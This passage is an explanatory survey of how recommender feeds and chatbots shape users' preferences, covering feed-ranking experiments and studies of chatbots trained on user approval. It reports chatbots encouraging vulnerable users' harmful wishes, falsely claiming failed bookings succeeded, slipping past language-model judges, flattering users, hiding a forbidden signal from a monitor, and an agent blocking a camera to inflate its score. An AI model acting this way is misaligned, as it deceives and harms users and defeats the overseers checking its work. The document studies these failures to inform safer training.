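A third limit does separate Bob from Diana. Kanwal and Tran model beliefs separately from preferences, and require that errors in the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences don't increase on average. Converting Bob gives him false beliefs, while nudging Diana need not give her any. Modeling beliefs separately thus adds information that the two identical sets of reward functions lacked. Somebody has to decide which beliefs are false, though, and Kanwal and Tran restrict the limit to factual error, excluding moral disagreement. The limit also doesn't address a reader who comes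 to prefer clips to analysis without believing anything untrue.

Kanwal and Tran present all this as a sketch, and leave the tolerances, the measures of distance and the baseline to be chosen.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) applies a similar idea to real conversations with chatbots, using written criteria to separate distorted values from genuinely developed ones. Signs of distortion include a user who feels talked into a moral position, or who adopts the chatbot's moral framing wholesale and later rejects it. Signs of development include pushing back, arriving at a view that fits one's deeper commitments, and describing the decision as one's own. Regret counts only if the user connects it to something the chatbot said. Unlike most definitions of manipulation, these criteria can be checked against a transcript. But they are likely to miss a contented Bob who regrets nothing and says he made up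 his own mind.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) likewise distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, which an AI system should follow, from changes it might ignore. For example, a designer might give priority to judgements people reached after deliberating over all the information in front of them. The paper stresses that a designer must know what caused a change before choosing how to respond. A record of clicks or ratings is therefore not enough if it shows only that a preference changed.

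Reflection can also come earlier, before a system has a reward function. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to guide people through a conversation about what they value, on the view that preferences in unfamiliar situations often form only during reflection. Kanwal and Tran cite related evidence that the wording of a question changes the answer. For instance, people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the facts are the same.

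If that is right, the question of what the user would have preferred without the system may have more than one answer. The reader of the invented feed might value analysis at 5 after a conversation about what they want from the news, and at 3 in a quick survey, even if the feed influenced neither figure. The designer has to choose how to ask as well as a baseline, and an AI system that leads the conversation could influence the answer.

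Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is insufficient where a person's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. They suggest that the right comparison depends on the setting, and for an educational system might be a human tutor. A change in what pupils enjoy would then count against a maths program only if it were larger than the change a good teacher would cause. For a news feed the nearest equivalent might be a human editor, but editors disagree about what readers should come to care about, so the designer would have to pick one.

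## Experiments on real feeds

A platform could test most of the proposed baselines on real users, including a random feed, a chronological feed and one chosen by a human editor. In a randomised experiment, the platform randomly assigns users to keep the ordinary feed or get the alternative. The two groups are alike on average at the start, so any later difference beyond chance is an effect of the feeds. Results from the group with the alternative feed therefore estimate how the other group would have turned out, on average, under that baseline.

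Most of the published experiments measure political attitudes. A common outcome measure is affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards the opposing party compared with warmth towards one's own. Surveys often measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

### Taking the ranking away

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default ranking to a reverse-chronological feed. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. Their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly. A companion experiment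 removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), this greatly reduced the political news they saw but didn't detectably change their attitudes either.

The ranking may still have an effect. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* puts the effect of a month and a half of changed ranking at less than 0.03 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another. Affective polarisation in the US grew by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or a little under 0.03 a year. So the experiments could have missed an effect large enough to produce a year's growth in six weeks. The evaluation concludes that they were too small to test whether social media has contributed substantially to polarisation, though it gives other reasons to doubt that it has.

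The other influences on these users also stayed the same. An article in Tech Policy Press points out that people hold fairly stable attitudes about things that matter to them, and that briefly changing one source of information often has no measurable effect.

### Changing what the ranking promotes

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rerank the feeds of 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. All users saw unaltered feeds for three days. For the next seven days, the extension moved flagged posts down for some users and inserted extra ones for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

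Users who saw 91% fewer flagged posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Users who saw 23% more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in national polarisation. Anger and sadness also shifted while people were scrolling, but the survey afterwards showed no lasting difference. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so asking users whether a feed has changed them is a poor substitute for a control group.

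A longer experiment, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller effect. For six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X were assigned either the usual ranking or one of five alternatives. Some alternatives promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and another added news from credible sources. Taken together, the alternatives reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, which included narrowing the gap between the two parties' ratings by about 1.5 degrees.

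This effect is below the Integrity Institute's ceiling of 0.03, so the Facebook experiments, which many people read as evidence of no effect, are compatible with an effect as large as the one Stray and colleagues count as a success. The two teams also tested different changes, so neither result shows what the other team's change would do.

### Choosing from a different menu

None of these outcomes is a preference in the sense that counterfactual scoring needs. Someone can feel warmer towards the other party and still want exactly the same posts. An eight-week experiment on the social network Bluesky measured users' beliefs about other people, which are not preferences either. Northwestern University (2026) reports that an engagement-based feed reduced users' ability to perceive social norms, compared with a chronological feed and one that gave less weight to extreme users.

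*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on an imitation of YouTube. In three of them, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each following video from four recommendations. A balanced recommender offered two videos from each side, while a slanted one offered three from the same side as the last video and one from the other.

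Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often under the slanted recommender than under the balanced one, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. But people picking at random would have shifted by about 12 points, because the slanted recommender offered more videos from one side, so the change in viewing is no evidence of a change in taste. A system that learned preferences from these clicks without accounting for which videos were offered would infer a shift in taste that may not have happened. The choice model for the simulated recommender therefore includes each item's share of the slate.

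The choice of recommender had little effect on attitudes, which the researchers measured on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Most differences between the recommenders were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 in one of the minimum-wage experiments. The experiments were able to detect persuasion, because the choice of first video moved moderates' attitudes by two to three times the smallest recommender effect they could reliably have detected.

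The average session lasted 23 minutes, so Liu and colleagues don't rule out effects from years of viewing or on a small group of susceptible people. An average can hide such a group. Liu and colleagues note that a shift of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved up one level on every five-point question. The same shift would result if 4% of people moved from one end of the scale to the other and nobody else moved.

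### Off does not undo on

The experiments on Facebook and Instagram and Kalra's month of random posts in India all removed algorithmic ranking from the feeds of people who already had it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both removing the ranking and adding it. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one of the two for about seven weeks, regardless of which they had used before. The effects below are in standard deviations.

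| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Conservative share of accounts followed | +0.17 | +0.01 |

Switching the algorithm on made opinions more conservative, but switching it off did not make them more liberal. For example, 25% of people who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party identity did not change, and the University of St.Gallen suggests this is because it takes longer to change than opinions on current issues.

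Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users posts by conservative activists, and some users followed those activists. A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts. In a small subsample, the chronological feeds of users who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of users who had not.

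This is a problem for using the reverse-chronological feed as a baseline policy. A designer might compute that feed from the accounts a user follows today, but the system under test influenced which accounts the user follows. The baseline is supposed to be independent of the system, so it shouldn't depend on the system's earlier decisions. To remove that dependence, the designer would need to know which accounts the user would have followed without the algorithm, which is itself a counterfactual.

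The evidence for the asymmetry is incomplete, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The two columns describe different people, since 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The difference persists after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, but the researchers accept that people who opt out of the default may also react differently to what they see. Removing the algorithm from its existing users for seven weeks had no detectable effect on their opinions. A plausible explanation is that the algorithm had already changed those opinions, but the design can't confirm this.

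### Does changing people pay?

In the simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, the recommender shifted users well away from their original tastes in only ten slates. The experiments on real feeds suggest that political attitudes are much harder to change, at least within weeks. They provide less evidence about tastes in music or video, which may be more flexible.

The experiments also give little direct evidence of an incentive to change people. A feed trained for engagement would gain from polarising its users only if polarised users engaged more. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes in either direction. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but the flagged ones drew no more than moderate political posts. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the less polarising feeds reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook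 and 0.2 on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 on X. If those figures hold more widely, training a feed for engagement would give some reward for polarising people on Facebook and Reddit, and for depolarising them on X.

But these figures combine the direct effect of posts on clicks with their effect through the reader's opinions, and only the second gives a control incentive over those opinions. The X algorithm promoted posts with nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so it may have shifted opinions only as a side effect of showing popular posts.

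A two-stage experiment could test the second route. Researchers would first give two groups different feeds, then give both the same feed and see whether the group whose opinions had shifted engaged more. But the first stage would also change users' habits and the accounts they follow, so even a clear difference in engagement would not prove that the change in opinions caused it. The same difficulty arises with Armstrong and Gorman's newcomer, who learned to use a mace while coming to prefer it.

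### From a group to a person

Suppose an experiment finds that 60% of users want posts on some topic under feed A, and 40% of similar users want them under feed B. Feed A then created this taste in at least 20% of users, and possibly more.

Call the share who want the topic only under A x%. Then 60 − x per cent want it under both feeds, x − 20 per cent want it only under B, and 60 − x per cent want it under neither. No share can be negative, so x lies anywhere from 20 to 60. Three of the possibilities are:

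| Users who want the topic | Lowest x | Reactions to A and B independent | Highest x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under both feeds | 40% | 24% | 0% |
| Only under A | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| Only under B | 0% | 16% | 40% |
| Under neither feed | 40% | 24% | 0% |

Every column gives 60% under A and 40% under B. A larger experiment would measure those two totals more precisely but could not show which column is true, because each person gets only one feed. The path-specific score had a similar problem with readers who came back for a second day.

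The two totals are enough to score a feed that shows everyone the same items. When it shows the topic, 40% of the people who see it would have wanted it under feed B, whichever column is true. But a personalised feed might show the topic only to the 60% of users who want it now. The share of those users who would also have wanted it under feed B is two thirds if the first column is true and zero if the last column is.

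The results from X leave a similar range. Among users who had started on the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed thought the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. The share who held that view only because of the algorithm could be anything from about 5% to 25%. Even a finding of no effect is compatible with large individual changes. Among users who had started on the algorithmic feed, 23.4% of those who stayed on it held the view, compared with 22.4% of those who switched. The experiment alone can't rule out the implausible case in which nobody would hold the view under both feeds, and the feed would therefore determine the opinion of almost 46% of users.

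Further assumptions narrow the range. If feed A never puts anybody off the topic, the first column must be true and the answer is exactly 20%. That assumption is risky, since people can tire of a topic or react against it. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, moderates who started with a conservative video spent 4.9 minutes less on the platform under the slanted recommender. In another, moderates who started with a liberal video spent 7.3 minutes more. Assuming that each person's reactions to the two feeds are independent gives 36%, but there is rarely a good reason to assume this, because the same interests influence both reactions.

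Surveying users before the experiment can narrow the range without such assumptions. Suppose half the users were already interested in the topic, and of these 90% want it under A and 80% under B. Of the other half, 30% want it under A and none under B. The totals are still 60% under A and 40% under B. But in the first half, at most 20% can want the topic only under A, because the other 80% want it under B. In the second half, exactly 30% want it only under A. Over all users, the range for this share shrinks to between 20% and 25%.

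Giving each person both feeds in turn would solve the problem if the first feed had no lasting effect on them. The possible asymmetry on X is a reason to doubt that.

Experiments could still usefully test the method for estimating natural preference shifts. A platform could forecast how many users would want each topic under random recommendations, then give some users random recommendations and compare the results with the forecast. This might reveal a bad forecast, but the penalty depends on each user's own natural tastes, and two models could both match the group totals while disagreeing about which users had changed.

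### Users with no recorded starting point

The survey in the last example has to take place before the feed affects anybody. But researchers mostly recruit people who have used a platform for years, and the feed may already have shaped their opinions before the first survey. Even the chronological users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had opted out of the default algorithmic feed, so many of them had presumably seen it.

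A platform could avoid this by randomising new accounts. It would record users' stated interests when they sign up and give a random share of users the baseline feed from the first day. New users would still bring tastes shaped by other platforms, but those would be the same on average in both groups.

Keeping people on a baseline they find dull is harder, and all of Sparr's simulated users eventually left it. If the users most susceptible to the ordinary feed are also the first to leave the baseline, researchers can no longer infer from those who remain how the whole group would have developed. This was a minor problem over seven weeks on X, where 22.7% of participants who had to switch feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who did not. It could be serious in an experiment lasting several years.

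### Other people's feeds

These experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people while millions of others keep theirs, so the participants still see posts by people whom the ordinary ranking influences. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post by the Ranking Challenge team, notes that less polarised people also share less polarising material. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a larger effect if a whole platform changed its ranking, partly because people who write posts for a living would adapt to it. They also couldn't alter feeds on phones.

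An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a calmer feed makes each user 1 degree warmer towards the other party, and each user also warms by half the average warming among the people they follow. If only a few scattered users get the calmer feed, the people they follow hardly change, and an experiment finds an effect of 1 degree. If everyone gets it, the average warming w satisfies w = 1 + 0.5w, so w is 2 degrees, twice the effect found in the experiment.

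Spillovers also create a loophole in counterfactual scoring. Suppose a designer scores the invented feed by the tastes each reader would have had if that reader had received random posts while everybody else's feed stayed the same. The reader's friends would still have passed on outrage clips, so the reader's baseline tastes depend on what the feed showed the friends:

- posts shown to friends → what the friends share → the reader's tastes under the baseline → the score

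The theorem on control incentives implies that this path can give the feed an incentive to influence the baseline tastes themselves. The feed could raise its score for one reader by getting that reader's friends to prefer clips, and do the same for each friend in turn. To remove this incentive, the designer has to define the baseline as a world where everyone sees random posts at the same time. Experiments that randomise individuals provide no data about that world. Randomising whole towns or circles of friends would come closer, but posts travel between them, and a platform has far fewer towns than users to compare.

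## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

A chatbot can influence a person more directly than a feed can, because it writes each reply for one user, often after that user has described their worries. The same user may then rate the reply thumbs up or thumbs down. If the developer trains on those ratings, the chatbot is scored by the person it has just influenced.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that developers have reasons to train chatbots on user ratings, because the ratings are free, unlike paid annotators, and training on them can make a product more personal and more popular. They also tested what other effects this training can have.

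### Four kinds of conversation

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users. A further model wrote about 128,000 openings for conversations of four kinds:

- In therapy talk, a user describes a temptation, such as gambling or violence, and likes replies that encourage it.
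- In booking assistance, a user asks for a ticket or a table. The booking tool fails, but the user can't see that.
- In action advice, a user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.
- In political questions, a user's wording reveals an opinion, and the user likes agreement.

The simulated users rated replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations served as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. Training made the chatbot more likely to give replies like the thumbs-up examples and less likely to give replies like the thumbs-down ones, and then the cycle began again with the updated chatbot. Conversations lasted one exchange in the therapy-talk and political-question settings, and two in the other settings.

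Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had shown very little of it outside action advice. In one published example, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets considers selling medicine from work to pay for more. The trained chatbot describes this as borrowing and advises her on how to hide it. In booking assistance, the chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through. In action advice, it left out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Training three sizes of another open model, Gemma-2, gave similar results.

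The researchers acknowledge that some of the set-up is artificial. In real use, booking tools usually work, and harmful choices don't reliably lead to better ratings. The experiments show that ordinary training on approval can produce manipulation, but not how often it would with real users.

### Two users in a hundred

Most people seeking help with an addiction would probably dislike being told to give in. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into "gameable" users, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and others, who rewarded good advice. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

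Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else suitable advice. A developer watching average ratings could easily miss this. If the harmful replies raised those users' ratings from 3 to 9, the overall average would rise by only 0.12 points.

The chatbot could identify gameable users without seeing the word "gullible". In one follow-up experiment, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned that users who liked red were gameable and users who liked blue were not. In another, the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot could tell the groups apart only by how they responded. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the rest.

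### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into every round of training, up to 75% of the total, but it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy talk. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests could wrongly conclude that the safety data had worked. The tests had barely detected the harm even before the safety data was added, and when only 2% of users were gameable, they showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

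The other remedy was a second language model, the judge, that read each conversation and removed harmful ones from the training data. The four versions tested included one with a written set of principles and one that turned rejected conversations into thumbs-down examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge caught most of the plainly harmful replies, but the chatbot learned to produce them anyway from the borderline replies that got through.

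In booking assistance, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. It learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often failed to flag this subtler tactic, even though its input showed the failed booking and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception.

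When the researchers let a trained therapy chatbot reason privately before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that this written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply. The reasoning would still mislead an overseer who believed it.

### Flattery, false beliefs and changed wants

These four cases involve different kinds of influence, and counterfactual preferences would help with only some of them.

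| Conversation | What earns approval | What has changed in the user | Verdict by the preferences the user would have had without the chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy talk | Support for what the user already wants to do | Perhaps nothing | Probably the same, for a gameable user |
| Political questions | Agreement | Perhaps nothing | Probably the same |
| Booking assistance | A false report, or a reason not to book | A belief, or the wish to travel | Worse, if the judge knows what happened |
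| Action advice | A nudge towards something the user then enjoys | A decision, and then perhaps a taste | Possibly worse |

In the first two rows, the chatbot benefits because the user already liked agreement before the conversation. Removing the chatbot's influence wouldn't change that preference, so a score based on it would still reward flattery. Meta-preferences could help here. For example, one of the gameable users in the experiment is an IT manager who has tried for years to quit smoking. He may enjoy hearing that he needn't bother, but he would rather be someone who had quit.

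The lie about a booking gives the user a false belief. The user wanted a ticket before the conversation and still wants one afterwards, so a judge would need accurate facts more than an estimate of what the user would have wanted without the chatbot's influence. Only the cases of action advice and of talking someone out of a trip come close to the problem of the invented feed.

Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call the behaviour they found feedback gaming, and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as those to preferences or values. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, which would give such changes more time to increase the chatbot's reward. But training was unstable, and harmful behaviour was no more common than with one or two steps. The study is therefore strong evidence about flattery and deception, but much weaker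 evidence about chatbots that change people's tastes.

### The GPT-4o update

About six months later, a milder version of the problem appeared in a commercial chatbot, ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began withdrawing the update the next day.

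The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The assessment didn't isolate the effect of the ratings, so the episode can't show that they alone caused the problem.

The episode also shows that users' approval is a weak safeguard when a company decides whether to release a model. The small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it, and most of OpenAI's automatic tests looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

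OpenAI said in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce flattery that users tire of or come to regret. But rewarding satisfaction months later also gives a chatbot more time to change what satisfies its user. The assistant that soothes Alice until she is content with fast food would score well on long-term satisfaction.

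### What users rate highly

*Who's in Charge?*, whose criteria for distorted values appear in an earlier section, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the study's four authors work at Anthropic. A language model classified the conversations by their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

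Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three severe types, appearing in 0.076% of conversations. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Chatbots usually distorted a belief by confirming what the user already suspected, and rarely by making up something new.

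The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. They found that users had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They found no cases of distorted value judgements in this sample. But they saw each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed a user whose values changed over months, or one who regretted a decision and never came back to say so.

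In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user appeared to have taken on a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where the user's values or actions had visibly been distorted, and the signs of that often included regret. This matters for training on approval because thumbs-down ratings seem to reflect the harm that users notice but miss much of the rest.

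These are correlations among people who chose to leave a rating. The researchers point out that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply without the potential for harm. A chatbot that challenged a user's suspicions might have got an even better rating, or the user might have left.

### Out-persuading the experts

Changing someone's mind takes more skill than confirming what they already think, and recent AI systems have that skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament, even when the humans had chosen their issues, researched them, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses.

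The advantage seems to come from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length. Evidence on personalisation is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews one study in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile worked significantly better, and a larger one in which personalisation had only small effects.

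The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measure how well chatbots can persuade people when persuasion is the goal. They don't show that training on approval would lead a chatbot to use this ability, or that the changes extend to people's tastes and values. But they make it less reassuring that political attitudes barely moved in the experiments on feeds. Unlike a feed, a chatbot can answer a person's objections one by one.

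### Freezing the judge

No developer can ask the uninfluenced version of a user to rate a reply, but several existing methods replace the user's rating with one that the chatbot has less power over. The simplest is to train a preference model before release and then leave it alone. It represents the preferences of whoever supplied the original ratings, usually paid annotators. Nothing the chatbot does to its users afterwards can change the model, so lasting changes in their tastes earn it nothing through new ratings. (If the ratings came from the user, this is scoring by original preferences, with the same risk of lock-in.)

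However, a frozen model can also preserve bad judgements. If annotators liked flattery, the model will reward it. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that such models disagreed with most people about exaggerated features such as jargon and flattery. *Who's in Charge?* tested a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 prompts chosen because they tended to draw out harmful replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest barely changed the rate of harmful ones. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it would not correct a chatbot that already tended to give harmful replies.

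The user's changed preferences can also get back into the score. In a long conversation, a frozen model may receive the user's later messages as input along with the chatbot's replies. If the model was trained to score conversations that end in warm thanks highly, the chatbot can raise its score by turning the user into someone who thanks it. The invented feed had the same problem when its designer froze a click model trained on converted readers. To prevent this, the designer would have to exclude the user's reactions from what the model scores, which would also exclude honest complaints.

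### Ratings from outside the conversation

A developer can instead keep collecting new ratings, but from people who took no part in the conversation. The score then uses the raters' preferences about how a chatbot should treat someone else. Williams and colleagues see one clear advantage in this, which is that the chatbot normally has no information about who will rate it and so can't target a gullible rater as it targeted the 2% of gameable users. It can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

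Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others, published at about the same time, in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead outside raters about factual and coding questions. In the booking experiment, the chatbot found replies that got past the language-model judges, which were also outsiders. Even an outside rater who catches the problem can't know everything the user wants. A user who asks for a blunt opinion of their novel may want one, but a rater who prefers gentleness would teach the chatbot to ignore the request.

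### Feedback after the consequences

Users often like a reply because it makes them expect a good result. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show the evaluator a simulated result before collecting a rating.

The main example is a shopping assistant that can see the features and prices of three products, while the customer has to ask about them. After the conversation, a simulated customer decides what to buy, if anything. A language model acting as a world model then simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding that the television lacks the 8K resolution they needed. The evaluator rates the service only after this simulation.

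The argument for this compares two ways of valuing the customer's situation:

- foresight value = the average of U(s; θ) over the situations s that the customer believes likely
- hindsight value = the average of U(s; θ) over the situations s that the world model treats as likely

Here U measures how good a situation is for the customer, and θ stands for the customer's preferences. By making the customer too optimistic, the chatbot can raise the first value but not the second, because the world model's estimate doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

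Liang and colleagues trained two small language models on 10,000 comparisons for each kind of task, using a larger model to simulate the customer, the evaluator and the world. They set true utility at 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $800 when $600 would have been enough scored 0.75. When the models were trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero, but both rose when the models were trained on ratings given in hindsight.

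They then recruited 200 people to shop with the help of answers that the trained models had written in advance.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning how the purchase turned out | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

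A developer could not have used the first row to tell which assistant was better. The large gap in the other rows is good evidence that hindsight removes much of the reward for misleading people about facts. Training on hindsight ratings had less effect on sycophancy. On one test of it, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, and the model trained on hindsight ratings scored 0.667.

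The score uses the customer's preferences after the purchase, and the argument assumes these are the same as before, since θ is the same in both formulas. The experiment kept them fixed by telling participants what they needed. A real assistant could persuade a customer that resolution doesn't matter, sell them the cheaper set, and get a high hindsight rating. Final scoring has the same weakness, since Bob approves of his conversion once he has been converted.

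Training can also teach the chatbot to exploit errors in the world model, even though the chatbot can't create them. If the simulation wrongly treats refurbished laptops as reliable, a chatbot that steers customers towards them will get good simulated reviews.

### Approval for one reply at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar and colleagues) takes nearly the opposite approach by replacing rewards from later steps with an overseer's forecast. For a chatbot, each reply could count as one step.

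A loan experiment shows what the method prevents. A language model first rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow indicates the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality indicates it every time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

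Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, then used the difference to decide. The monitor detected almost none of this. Changing only the nationality on the applications sharply reduced the model's performance. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance. MONA no longer rewarded the first step for the results of the second, so training did not encourage the model to pass on a signal.

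In a second test, an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera with one of the boxes could score with both. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, and the fully short-sighted agent didn't. The short-sighted agent still needed a reasonable forecast from its overseer. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's approval, agents needed a somewhat longer planning horizon to do the task well.

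This would remove the reward a chatbot gets in action advice from a user's good mood after smoking a first cigarette. It would not prevent the harmful encouragement in therapy talk, which wins the user's approval within a single reply. The chatbot could still gain by misleading the overseer, whose idea of a good outcome may differ from the user's.

Farquhar and colleagues criticise hindsight feedback because it lets outcomes affect the score again. In the loan experiment, basing approval on a frozen copy's decisions brought back the hidden signals about nationality. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes approval that depends partly on actual outcomes as an open problem, since the method may come closer to ordinary reinforcement learning as that dependence grows.

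The two methods therefore protect against different problems. An overseer who never sees results can keep approving replies that mislead shoppers. An evaluator who does see them can reward a chatbot for a series of steps that leaves the user satisfied but with changed preferences. Showing simulated results to an overseer who also considers the customer's original requirements might combine some of the benefits, but the simulated customer's decisions would still depend on what the chatbot had said.

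### The judge nobody has tested

None of these methods estimates what the user would have wanted without the chatbot's influence. A limited search found no study that trained or tested a language model with such an estimate. In one of the nearest studies, on a different question, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar write L(x; y, y′) for how a person would judge answers y and y′ to a prompt x, including pairs the person never saw. A counterfactual preference model would need one more term, h, for what the chatbot had said to that person beforehand, but the data contain only one such history for each person.

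Simulated users might help fill the gap. Williams et al. and Liang et al. used language models to play users who had taken part in the conversation. A designer could instead give a language model only what the user wrote before the chatbot replied, and ask it to rate the replies as that user would. To check these ratings, researchers could randomly assign real people to talk to either the chatbot under test or a neutral one, then have both groups rate the same replies. Comparing the simulated ratings with the neutral group's average would show whether they were accurate on average, but not whether they were accurate for any particular person, for the same reason as with feeds.

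Language models may not simulate users well enough yet. Williams and colleagues had to replace the model that played their users in action advice because it was unrealistic, and found that language models were very bad at giving occasional thumbs up or down, as real users do. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may do better.

Even an accurate simulation would penalize honest persuasion. Suppose a customer insists on an 8K television, and the assistant correctly explains that nobody could see the difference from the customer's sofa. The customer now wants a cheaper set. A simulated customer who never heard the explanation still wants 8K, and so gives the assistant a lower score for recommending the cheaper set. The designer could tell the simulated customer the relevant facts without the sales talk, so that its beliefs are accurate but its tastes are uninfluenced, but someone would then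 have to decide which of the assistant's statements were facts.
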